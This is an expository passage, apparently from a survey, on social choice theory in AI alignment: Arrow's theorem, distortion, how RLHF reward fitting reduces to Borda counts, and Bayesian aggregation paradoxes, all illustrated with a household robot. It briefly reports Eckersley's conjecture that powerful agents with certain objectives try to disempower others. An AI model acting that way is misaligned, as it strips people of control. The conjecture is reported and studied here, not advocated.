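- The robot's own ranking is complete and transitive. It is complete if it compares every pair of options. It is transitive if, whenever curry ranks at least as high as soup and soup at least as high as pizza, curry ranks at least as high as pizza.
- The robot satisfies the Pareto condition.
- The robot's ranking of two options depends only on how each human ranks those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
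- No human is a dictator.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. Majority voting meets all but the second, which it fails on the rankings that produced a cycle in the previous section.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Curry | Soup | Pizza |
| Ben | Soup | Pizza | Curry |
| Cleo | Pizza | Curry | Soup |

Ana and Cleo prefer curry to soup, Ana and Ben prefer soup to pizza, and Ben and Cleo prefer pizza to curry. Whatever the robot cooks, there is another dish that two of the three would rather have.

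The proof shows that the first four conditions give one person all the power. A group is decisive if the robot must follow it whenever its members agree about a pair of options. The Pareto condition makes the whole household decisive. Suppose that Ana and Ben are decisive without Cleo, and that the three have the rankings in the table. Ana and Ben both prefer soup to pizza, so the robot ranks soup above pizza. If it also ranks curry above pizza, it sides with Ana against Ben and Cleo. If it doesn't, pizza ranks at least as high as curry, so soup ranks above curry and the robot sides with Ben against Ana and Cleo.

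Suppose that person is Ana, who got curry ranked above pizza. By independence, the robot will rank curry above pizza whenever she prefers curry and the other two prefer pizza. Now let Ana rank curry first, pizza second and soup third, while the other two put pizza first and rank curry and soup in either order. The robot ranks curry above pizza because Ana does, and pizza above soup because everyone does, so it must rank curry above soup. By independence, pizza's position doesn't affect that comparison, so the robot ranks curry above soup whenever Ana does. Similar steps cover every other pair and make her a dictator. The same kind of split works on any decisive group of two or more, so repeating it narrows the decisive group from the whole household to one person.

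Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds if the robot is given utilities it cannot compare across people. Suppose Ana values curry at 10 and pizza at 4, while Ben values them at 5 and 10. If each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, the robot must make the same choice after rescaling Ana's numbers to 1 and 0 and Ben's to 0 and 1. But Ana's numbers would also rescale to 1 and 0 if she valued curry at 4.1 and pizza at 4. Comparing the gap with a third dish would distinguish these cases, but under independence the robot's choice between curry and pizza cannot depend on a third dish. The robot can therefore use only the order of each person's two numbers, so Arrow's proof applies again.

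### Giving up one of the conditions

Some sets of preferences never produce a cycle. Suppose the housemates are choosing a temperature for the flat, and Ana's favourite is 18 degrees, Ben's is 20 and Cleo's is 23. If each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, 20 degrees wins every majority vote, because Ben and Cleo prefer it to anything colder and Ana and Ben prefer it to anything warmer. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with such preferences, called single-peaked, the middle person's favourite always has a majority over every alternative. However, the robot cannot make people's preferences single-peaked. The preferences over the three dishes in the table are not single-peaked in any order, because each dish is somebody's last choice, whereas nobody ranks the middle of any three temperatures last.

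Another way out is to drop independence. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another option. Suppose seven people in a house of ten rank curry first, soup second and pizza third, and the other three rank soup first, pizza second and curry third. Curry gets 14 points, soup 13 and pizza 3, so the robot makes curry. Now add a second pizza, almost identical to the first, which everyone ranks just below it. Curry gets 21 points and soup 23, so the robot makes soup, even though nobody has changed their mind about curry or soup. The Borda count treats the number of dishes ranked between two others as a sign of how strongly someone prefers one to the other, but adding or removing dishes can change that number.

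The robot can also choose an option by lottery instead of ranking them all. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe "maximal lotteries", which Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed. The margin of one lottery over another is the share of people who prefer the option drawn from the first minus the share who prefer the option drawn from the second, averaged over draws. A lottery is maximal if its margin over every other lottery is at least zero. This does not depend on how strong anyone's preferences are. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the maximal lottery gives each dish a probability of one third. If one dish beats every other by a majority, as curry does in the house of ten, the lottery always picks that dish.

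A robot that can compare utilities in a common unit avoids the impossibility by adding them. The sum gives a complete and transitive ranking, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares two options using only people's utilities for those two. But someone must justify the common unit (see the previous section).

### Whether the robot should keep its objective uncertain

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley draws the more general conclusion from theorems of this kind that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a single, certain objective. He relies on theorems about populations of different sizes, many of them by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, rather than on Arrow's theorem, which he attributes partly to a ban on comparing people's preferences that may not apply to AI. He also mentions the need to stop people misreporting their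 preferences, but that belongs to a related theorem covered in a later section.

One of these starts with a small population of very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living should not make things worse. If enough people were added, sharing welfare equally at a low level can then be at least as good, and raising everyone's welfare a little is better still. These three judgments imply that a huge population with very low welfare is better than the small, happy one. Yet many people believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any huge population with very low welfare. Each of the four judgments is plausible, but together they form a cycle.

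Eckersley considers two ways for an AI system to represent the conflict. The first is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that the system must then leave at least two links of the cycle undecided, because if it left only one undecided, transitivity would rank that pair in the opposite order to the cycle. The second is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one link, so the probabilities of breaking each link add up to at least 1. In a cycle with k links, at least one link therefore has a probability of 1/k or more of being broken. The dinner cycle has three links, and each housemate's ranking breaks exactly one of them, so a robot that gives each housemate's ranking a probability of one third breaks each link with probability one third, which is exactly the bound.

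These results show how much uncertainty is needed to keep all four judgments, but not that we should keep them all. Some philosophers reject one of them instead. Eckersley replies that designers shouldn't build such a choice into a machine, because there is too little agreement about which judgment to reject.

If an uncertain robot averages utility over the possible objectives and picks the action with the highest score, as Ana's robot did with her two types, the averages form a complete ranking. Like any complete ranking, it breaks a link in the cycle. Uncertainty changes what the robot does only if the robot can learn more or follows some other decision rule. One of Eckersley's suggestions is that the robot take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a human. This is sensible when the human knows something the robot doesn't, but it helps less with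 the dinner cycle, where the robot already knows all three rankings and nobody eats if it does nothing.

Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. A robot that is unsure of Ana's type has a reason to let her correct it, because it can learn from her correction. This reason does not depend on impossibility theorems.

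### Measuring what is lost without utilities

Suppose Ana values curry, soup and pizza at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. As in the earlier example, soup has the highest total but is neither person's first choice. It totals 0.8, while curry and pizza each total 0.6. A robot that sees only first choices and settles on curry loses 0.2 every evening compared with soup, or 20 after a hundred dinners. Fickinger and colleagues found this steadily growing loss with several humans but not with one.

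Seeing the full rankings would not be enough either. Ana and Ben would give the same rankings if Ana valued curry, soup and pizza at 0.98, 0.02 and 0 and Ben valued them at 0, 0.02 and 0.98, but soup would then be a far worse choice than curry or pizza. A rule's "distortion" measures this loss as the largest possible ratio of the best achievable total utility to the total the rule achieves, across all utilities consistent with what the robot has seen. Utilities need some limit, and a common choice is to make each person's utilities sum to 1. The results for Ana and Ben's rankings are below, with utilities in the order curry, soup, pizza.

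| The robot's plan | Worst case for Ana | Worst case for Ben | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always soup | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | Unlimited |
| Always curry | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 0, 1 | 4 |
| Curry or pizza by coin toss | ½, ½, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 2 |
| Soup 1/7, curry 3/7, pizza 3/7 | ½, ½, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 1.75 |

The last plan is the best available. Randomising protects the robot when it doesn't know the utilities, because no single set of utilities makes every dish it might cook a bad choice.

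The guarantees get worse with more options. Suppose n people rank m dishes, and the robot picks the dish that the most people rank first. At least n/m people rank that dish first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, because it is their favourite and their utilities sum to 1. Its total utility is therefore at least n/m², while no dish can total more than n, so the distortion is at most m². According to *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), no rule without randomness can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

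Lotteries do much better. Craig Boutilier and colleagues, in work published in 2012 and extended in 2015, proved that the best possible distortion for a lottery is at least of order √m, and they found lotteries that come close to this limit. An example with a hundred people and a hundred dishes shows why the limit exists. The people form ten groups of ten, and each group has a different favourite dish. One group values its favourite at 1 and everything else at 0. The other ninety people value every dish at 0.01, and nobody can tell from the rankings which group has the strong preference. That group's favourite has a total of 10.9, and every other dish has 0.9. Any lottery gives at least one group's favourite a chance of a tenth or less. If that is the dish with the high total, the lottery's expected total is at most 1.9, less than a fifth of 10.9.

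One of Boutilier's lotteries gives a dish 1 point from each person who ranks it first, ½ from each who ranks it second, ⅓ from each who ranks it third, and so on. Half the time it draws a dish with probability proportional to its points, and half the time it draws from all the dishes with equal probability. Its distortion is of order √(m log m), and *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) reports that no lottery based on points for ranking positions can improve on this order. Fickinger and colleagues adapt the idea to a robot that learns by handing over control. The robot carries out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before, so they move on to their second favourite, then their third, and reveal their ranking.

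Stronger assumptions about utilities give far better guarantees. Suppose each person's dissatisfaction with an option is their distance from it in some shared space, such as their distance from a proposed bus stop. Then the best rule without randomness has a distortion of 3, however many options there are. The best lottery found so far has a distortion of about 2.137, and no lottery can go below 2.1126. But this assumption restricts tastes. If Ana likes both curry and soup, the two must be close together, so Ben cannot love curry and hate soup.

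Inconsistent choices can help too. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a model by Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia in which people vote for each option with a probability equal to its utility. In the first example, Ana would vote for curry 60 per cent of the time and soup 40 per cent, and Ben for pizza 60 per cent and soup 40 per cent. After a hundred votes each, soup would have about 80 votes and the others about 60 each, so the robot could find the best compromise by counting votes. If Ana and Ben always voted for their favourites, soup would get no votes, and the robot could not tell from the count that it was the best compromise.

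### Fitting one utility function to many people

Developers of language models face this problem on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, many people compare pairs of a model's answers. The developers fit a single reward function to all the comparisons and then train the model to produce answers with a high reward. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

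1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r is the reward. This would suit a single person who makes occasional mistakes. With many people of unknown types, the fit has to turn their disagreements into one scale.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the resulting scale ranks options by their Borda count, which is each option's average win rate against the others, rescaled. Fitting the scale means finding the rewards that make the observed comparisons most likely. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its observed win rate, because if the prediction were too low, raising that option's reward would improve the fit. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. An option's predicted win rate rises with its reward, so options with higher observed win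 rates get higher rewards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show how a Borda count differs from adding utilities. It replaces each person's utility for an option with the share of options that the person likes less, then averages those shares. This is another way of putting people on a common scale, but it gives little weight to extreme preferences. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. Those users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If the information lowers utility by 1 point for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20 per cent, its average utility is 1.2. But users prefer the answer without it in four comparisons out of five, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

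Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the higher average utility. The ranking from comparisons matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent between options and follow the same distribution for each. That condition fails for the Pell Grant because users disagree about it far more than about most advice.

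They propose learning a range of possible utilities for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested this on a data set in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, with no labels to show the model which was which. They also collected "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of these prompts. A model that learned ranges, and scored each answer near the bottom of its range, did so for 13 per cent. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. Scoring answers this way is cautious, but it can rule out an answer that most people want because a few might hate it.

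The second pizza distorts the result here too. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and each version counts as a separate opponent in the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. If each pizza counts as half a dish, curry wins again in the house of ten. Developers still have to decide which answers are close to each other.

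### When the reward function is too simple

The Borda result assumes that every answer can have its own reward. In practice, a reward model must score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features that answers share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are a weighted sum of features. It proves that the standard way of fitting the weights, and a broad family of similar methods, can violate the Pareto condition.

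A simplified version of their example has ten people and two features. Answer A scores 2 and 1 on the features, B scores 1 and 1, and C scores 0 and 0. Each answer has a near copy that scores slightly lower on the first feature. The copy of C also scores higher on the second feature, by half the amount it loses on the first. Seven people weight the features 1 and 3, so they rank A above B above C. The other three weight them −1 and 0, so they rank C above B above A. All ten prefer the copy of C to C, the seven because the gain on the second feature outweighs the loss on the first, and the other three because they prefer lower scores on the first feature.

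If the copies are close enough to the originals, the fitted weights are about 0.58 and 0, because the first feature alone best fits the comparisons among A, B and C. The reward function therefore ranks C above its copy, although everyone prefers the copy. It also fails pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward function to produce a ranking if it can and if a majority agrees with each comparison in that ranking. Here seven of the ten people share a complete ranking, but the fitted weights do not reproduce it.

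Limiting people's preferences is one way to avoid Arrow's theorem, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the model with features resembles this approach. But in that model the limit also applies to the robot's ranking, which may rule out every good compromise. Ge and colleagues found that fitting the reward to majority opinions instead of individual comparisons restores majority consistency but still violates the Pareto condition. Every rule of this kind that uses only majority opinions violates that condition.

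They then designed a rule that satisfies both conditions. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by a majority, and puts the answer with the highest count first if some set of weights allows it. It fills the remaining places in the same way and never ranks an answer above one that everyone prefers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) finds suitable rewards by linear programming instead. Its method breaks majority cycles by discarding some of their comparisons, but never a unanimous one. The resulting rewards also put an answer first whenever a majority prefers it to each of the others. None of these conditions concerns total utility, so a rule can satisfy all of them and still leave out the Pell Grant.

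### How much utility RLHF loses

Gölz and colleagues measured that loss. They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own, with a number β that says how reliably choices follow utilities. With one comparison per person and no limit on how many people take part, they proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

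which is close to β/2 when β is large.

The proof uses a population in which every dish wins half of its comparisons, although one dish has a higher average utility than the rest. Suppose β is 5, and that 5 per cent of people value curry at 1 and every other dish at 0, while the rest value curry at 0 and every other dish at about 0.02. The people who love curry nearly always choose it, and the others choose it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so the robot cannot tell which dish is curry, even though curry's average utility is 0.05 and any other dish's is about 0.02, a ratio of about 2.5. A very strong preference can only raise a person's probability of choosing a dish from one half to nearly 1, so it affects the results less than its strength would warrant.

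Maximal lotteries achieve the best possible guarantee. Nash learning from human feedback, the AI method based on them, trains a model whose answers people prefer, on average, at least as often as those of any rival model. RLHF has a weaker guarantee. When β is large, its distortion can reach at least about β, and it never exceeds the square of the formula above.

| β | Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
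|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

These figures assume that training can change the model freely. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original, and under that restriction Gölz and colleagues found cases where RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. In their example, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the model can hardly ever give. The fitted rewards describe that answer well but put the other two in the wrong order, and the model has to choose mainly between those two. Nash learning keeps its guarantee because it compares only models that the restriction allows.

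*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of answers that people compare and the distribution of the original model's answers. The paper studied a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. When the two distributions are the same, this version's distortion is at most a constant times β, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. When they differ, the distortion grows in proportion to β times a measure of the mismatch. Developers can therefore avoid the worst cases without giving up RLHF by choosing carefully which answers people compare.

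### Different answers for different people

All these methods produce one policy for everyone, but a chatbot can give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that uses one comparison per person and meets the optimal bound for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. It learns a lottery for each group, and a person who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' lotteries.

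The test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by features such as age and expertise. The method was given one simulated comparison per person, and its choices were then scored against the ratings. For the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Serving a coffee at random scored 1.12, so Nash learning, which learns one policy for the whole population, did worse on this measure than random choice. Ana and Ben's robot could use such a method to make each of them a coffee, but not to choose a dinner that they have to share.

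Asking each person more than one question also helps. Suppose half the people in one town love curry and hate soup while the other half feel the opposite, and everyone in a second town is indifferent and picks at random. Each dish wins half of its comparisons in both towns. If the robot asks everyone the same question on two evenings, each person's answers always match in the first town but match only half the time in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions on how preferences depend on features, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of types, so the robot could use any welfare function. This works only if the robot records which answers came from the same person, and developers lose that information when they pool answers anonymously.

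## Impossibility results for humans with different beliefs

The robot can start a building job on the old shed behind Ana and Ben's flat. The job will produce a workshop if the shed's back wall is strong and a garden room if it is weak. Ana wants a workshop and thinks the wall is probably strong, while Ben wants a garden room and thinks it is probably weak. Leaving the shed alone is worth 0 to each of them.

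| | Workshop | Garden room | Probability that the wall is strong | Expected utility of starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Ben | −2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each housemate expects a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 from starting, so both want the robot to start. If the robot gives their utilities equal weight, a workshop has an average utility of (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, and so does a garden room. Both are worse than leaving the shed alone, so the robot does not start, whatever it believes about the wall.

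Unequal weights don't help unless they are very unequal. If Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the robot's utilities are

- workshop: w − 2(1 − w) = 3w − 2
- garden room: −2w + (1 − w) = 1 − 3w.

The first is negative whenever w is below two thirds, and the second whenever w is above one third. So for every weight between one third and two thirds, the robot refuses whatever it believes about the wall. Above two thirds, it may start if it is confident enough that the wall is strong. Using Ana's probability of 0.8, it starts only if her weight is above 7/9. If it averages the two forecasts and uses 0.5, it refuses at every weight, because starting is then worth −0.5 to both Ana and Ben.

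The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described this kind of conflict in 1968, using a panel of experts. Metschl gives a version with two people and two options, x and y, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*. Alice's expected utility is 4.4 for x and 5.0 for y, and Bob's is 4.1 for x and 6.9 for y, so both prefer y. But if we average their probabilities and average their utilities, the expected utility is 6 for x and 4.45 for y, which favors x.

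### Three theorems

Three theorems rule out the alternatives to averaging too, so the problem in these examples is not specific to that method. All three concern Bayesian decision makers, meaning people who assign probabilities to states and maximise expected utility.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered procedures that build a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from its members' values. They required that the group adopt its members' beliefs when those are all the same, and that the procedure satisfy the ex ante Pareto condition. They proved that one member's beliefs must then determine the group's.

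Under such a procedure, the robot has to fix its probability without looking at anyone's utilities. Suppose it chooses 0.7 for the building job. Some pair of utilities will then make it refuse a plan that both housemates want. For example, if a garden room were worth −3 to Ana instead of −2, starting would be worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 to her by her own forecast, but 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 at the robot's probability. Starting would be worth 0.4 to Ben by his own forecast, but 0.3 − 1.4 = −1.1 at the robot's probability. Both values are negative at the robot's probability, so their weighted sum can't be positive and the robot refuses.

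We can find such tastes for every probability strictly between 0.2 and 0.8. A probability outside that range fails even if the housemates have identical tastes, which leaves only Ana's forecast and Ben's. At 0.9, for instance, the robot would accept some bets on the wall being strong that both housemates would turn down.

Hylland and Zeckhauser's conclusion is about beliefs. In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish reached a conclusion about both beliefs and values, for two people. They allowed outcomes to be lotteries with known odds, but did not assume that the robot combines beliefs and values separately. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* proves a closely related result. Suppose two people have different probabilities, and neither person's utility function is a rescaled copy of the other's or of its opposite. If the robot maximises expected utility and follows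 their unanimous strict preferences, it must take both its probabilities and its utilities from one of them.

The argument runs as follows for Ana and Ben, with the utility of leaving the shed alone set to 0 for the robot too.

1. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the robot's value for any plan must be a × (Ana's expected utility) + b × (Ben's expected utility), where neither a nor b is negative. That step never required them to have the same beliefs, so each expected utility uses that person's own forecast.
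2. Beliefs make no difference to a plan with a certain result. The robot's utility for a result that is worth u to Ana and v to Ben is therefore au + bv.
3. Now take a plan that brings about this result if the wall is strong and leaves the shed alone if it is weak. A robot that gives a strong wall probability p values the plan at p(au + bv). By step 1, the value must also be 0.8au + 0.2bv.
4. Setting the two equal gives a(p − 0.8)u + b(p − 0.2)v = 0. For a workshop, where u is 1 and v is −2, this means that a(p − 0.8) is twice b(p − 0.2). For a garden room, it means that b(p − 0.2) is twice a(p − 0.8). Both can be true only if both quantities are zero.
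5. Since p can't be 0.8 and 0.2 at once, either a or b is zero. If b is zero, p is 0.8 and the robot's utilities are a multiple of Ana's, so she dictates both its beliefs and its values. If a is zero, Ben does.

If the weights a and b are both one half, no possible probability of a strong wall fits the values from step 1. That step gives a value of 0.2 to "workshop if the wall is strong, otherwise nothing" and −0.7 to "garden room if the wall is strong, otherwise nothing". The robot's utility is −0.5 for both the workshop and the garden room, so the probability of a strong wall would have to be −0.4 to produce the first value and 1.4 to produce the second.

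Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the result to any number of people and to Savage's framework, which has no lotteries with known odds. The proof relies instead on Savage's assumption that any event can be divided into smaller events in any proportion. With more than two people, the result needs stronger conditions on how much they differ:

- If nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', with positive or negative weights, one person's utilities become the robot's.
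- If nobody's utilities are such a combination, allowing for an added constant, one person's probabilities become the robot's.
- If both conditions hold, the same person supplies both.

All this assumes only the ordinary Pareto condition. The stronger premise in Harsanyi's theorem requires a and b to both be positive, which rules out even a dictatorship, so no rule is left.

The word "dictator" also means slightly different things in these theorems. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem, a dictator determines the group's beliefs under a procedure that must work for many combinations of opinions. Mongin's theorem applies to a single household with fixed beliefs and tastes, and a dictator is someone whose probabilities and utilities match the robot's. Under Mongin's theorem, designers can still choose Ana in one household and a person more like Ben in the next.

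### When a compromise exists

No conflict arises if people share either beliefs or values. Harsanyi's theorem applies if they share beliefs, and the robot can average their forecasts if they share values. If Ben had Ana's tastes but kept his own forecast, starting would be worth 0.4 to Ana and −1.4 to Ben. The average is −0.5, which is also what a robot with their tastes and the average forecast of 0.5 would calculate.

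In a larger household, a compromise can exist even when people disagree about both forecasts and tastes. Suppose Ana and Ben are joined by Cleo, who has Ana's forecast and Ben's tastes, and Dev, who has Ben's forecast and Ana's tastes. Ana and Ben each expect a utility of 0.4 from the building job, while Cleo and Dev each expect −1.4, so the average is (0.4 + 0.4 − 1.4 − 1.4)/4 = −0.5. A robot that averages the four forecasts and the four sets of tastes also gets −0.5. The two calculations agree for every other plan that depends on the wall, so this robot maximises expected utility, respects unanimity and has no dictator.

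They agree because forecasts and tastes are uncorrelated in this household, so we can't infer which room someone wants from what they think of the wall. But with Ana and Ben alone, the person who wants a workshop is also the one who expects to get it. A robot that serves a large population may therefore face a milder conflict than one that serves a couple, provided people's hopes do not shape their forecasts.

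Another possible way to avoid the impossibility is to let each person hold a range of probabilities instead of one. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of a strong wall is between 0.7 and 0.9, Ben thinks it is between 0.1 and 0.3, and each prefers a plan only if it is better at every probability in their range. Both still prefer to start. If their ranges shared even one probability, they could not both have this preference, because at any single probability at most one of them gains from starting. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) reports a theorem of this kind that Danan and colleagues proved in 2016. When preferences are incomplete in this way, a rule based on the Pareto condition can take everyone's tastes into account only if the people share at least one probability distribution. The 2025 paper adds a new result that, under a modified Pareto condition, conflict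 can remain even when everyone has the same set of distributions.

### Designers who disagree about types

As the first section noted, a theorem about disagreement over states also covers disagreement over types, if its other assumptions hold. Suppose two designers, Farah and Greg, are deciding whether the robot should turn the spare room that Ana and Ben share into a music room. One housemate is a musical type who would gain 2, and the other is a quiet type who would lose 3. Farah is 80 per cent sure that Ana is the musical one, and gives Ana's utility a weight of 0.8 and Ben's 0.2. Greg is 80 per cent sure that Ben is the musical one, and gives Ana's utility a weight of 0.2 and Ben's 0.8.

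| | Score if Ana is musical | Score if Ben is musical | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 | 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2 | 0.4 |
| Greg | 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2 | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 | 0.4 |

These numbers come from the building job. Both designers want the music room, but if they compromise on equal weights, it scores −0.5 whichever housemate is musical. If they disagreed about only the type probabilities or only the weights, the robot could average whichever they disagreed about.

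The theorems assume that the utility of a result does not vary with the state. This assumption fails when the result is described as "a music room", as it did for a clean flat in the first section. It holds when the result is described as "Ana gains 2 and Ben loses 3", because Farah values that result at 1 whatever she believes about who is musical. Designers can therefore apply the theorems to type probabilities if they describe results by what each human gains, but they need a common unit of utility.

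Mongin shows that dropping the assumption altogether would remove the conflict. A robot that adds Ana's and Ben's expected utilities with equal weights acts like one that assigns probability 0.5 to the wall being strong and values a workshop at 0.4 if the wall is strong and −1.4 if it is weak, even though neither housemate cares about the wall for its own sake. The same behaviour also fits a probability of 0.8 with utilities of 0.25 and −3.5, so the robot no longer has any particular belief about the wall. Mongin concludes that dropping the assumption resolves the paradox only by giving up most of what makes the robot Bayesian.

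An intermediate approach lets utilities vary with the state but identifies each person's probabilities from extra information, such as how they would choose if they held other stated probabilities. Mongin finds that this again leads to dictatorship on any set of states where people's tastes differ enough. In *Shared Preferences and State-dependent Utilities* (2012), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld likewise find that a Bayesian compromise that respects unanimity exists only under very restrictive conditions.

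### Spurious unanimity

Since the premises conflict, at least one must be dropped, and Mongin would drop the Pareto condition. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he describes a small, poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life, and wants that to happen. The other group values that way of life, and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the citizens agree. Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

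Mongin calls such agreement "spurious unanimity" and argues that an observer who ranks one option above another should have reasons for doing so. People's preference for an option is not itself such a reason, since it may rest on a passing taste or on consequences they have not thought through. If the observer may not bring in outside reasons, only the people's own reasons are left. In the bridge example those reasons contradict each other, so the observer has no basis for ranking the options. Mongin concludes that the unanimous preference does not settle whether the organisation should build the bridge, not that it should refuse to build it.

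Even small differences in belief can produce spurious unanimity. Suppose Ana thinks the wall is 60 per cent likely to be strong and Ben thinks 55 per cent. Both also believe that a spinner has an 87 per cent chance of stopping on green. Ana then gives "strong wall and green" a probability of 52.2 per cent, and Ben gives it 47.9 per cent. Ana wants a workshop, so she favours building one if that combination occurs and a garden room if it does not. Ben agrees because he wants a garden room and thinks the combination probably will not occur. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework any difference in probabilities, together with one opposed preference between results, produces infinitely many cases like this.

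The Pareto condition has a separate problem even when people agree for the same reasons. In another of Mongin's examples, with numbers added here, an urn holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Ana and Ben each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. The robot sees neither ball, and asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, making the total one, and answers "odd". Anyone who drew a black ball thinks the total is probably zero and answers "even". If both answer "odd", both must have drawn white, so the robot can be certain that the total is two, which is even.

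If the housemates could bet a dinner on the answer, both would bet on "odd", and a robot that followed them would lose the bet. Once they heard each other's answers, they would both switch to "even". The robot should therefore get people to share what they know before it relies on their agreement. In the building case, sharing may also end the agreement, because if Ana and Ben came to hold the same forecast, Ana would want to start only if it was above two thirds, and Ben only if it was below one third.

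Mongin extends the charge of spurious unanimity to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. One group wants the first effect and dislikes the second, the other group feels the opposite, and each cares more about the effect it wants, so both support the bridge. Mongin holds that their agreement still carries no weight. This is harder to accept, because it would discredit most ordinary bargains, in which people usually want different things. Nobody in such a bargain has to be mistaken about the facts, whereas in the uncertain version the two groups' forecasts cannot both be accurate.

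### The case for respecting the agreement

Ana and Ben could reply that they know all this. Each has heard the other's forecast and still accepts the gamble based on their own. Metschl makes this point against proposals to discount unanimity, arguing that people may insist on their shared choice even when they know it rests on very different beliefs and values. Two friends who bet on a football match are in the same position, and few of us would think a third person entitled to stop them because only one can win.

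The reply is stronger because the equal-weight robot refuses without knowing anything about the wall, so it is not correcting anybody's mistake. A robot that knew the wall was weak could tell Ana so. Each housemate estimates that the refusal leaves them 0.4 worse off, so if the robot serves only the two of them, it is hard to say on whose behalf it refuses.

However, the robot knows that one housemate will gain 1 and the other will lose 2, whatever the state of the wall. If it could test the wall before starting, without any loss to either housemate, it would learn which room the job would produce, and with equal weights it would leave the shed alone. Ana and Ben each expect 0.4 if it starts without testing and 0 if it tests first, so both would ask it not to test. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that the job is good for them as a pair. But the defence is based on consent, and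 people can consent to a risk that they would rather not look into.

The weight consent deserves also depends on who gives it. Ana and Ben will live with the result, but the robot's designers, Farah and Greg, will not, and the housemate who turns out to be the quiet type has not agreed to lose 3 in the music room. The designers' agreement can count only as expert advice, and advice from two people who contradict each other on the facts is weak support for a plan. It is therefore much easier to justify overriding a plan that both designers prefer for conflicting reasons than one that the humans the robot serves prefer in the same way.

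### Direct or separate aggregation

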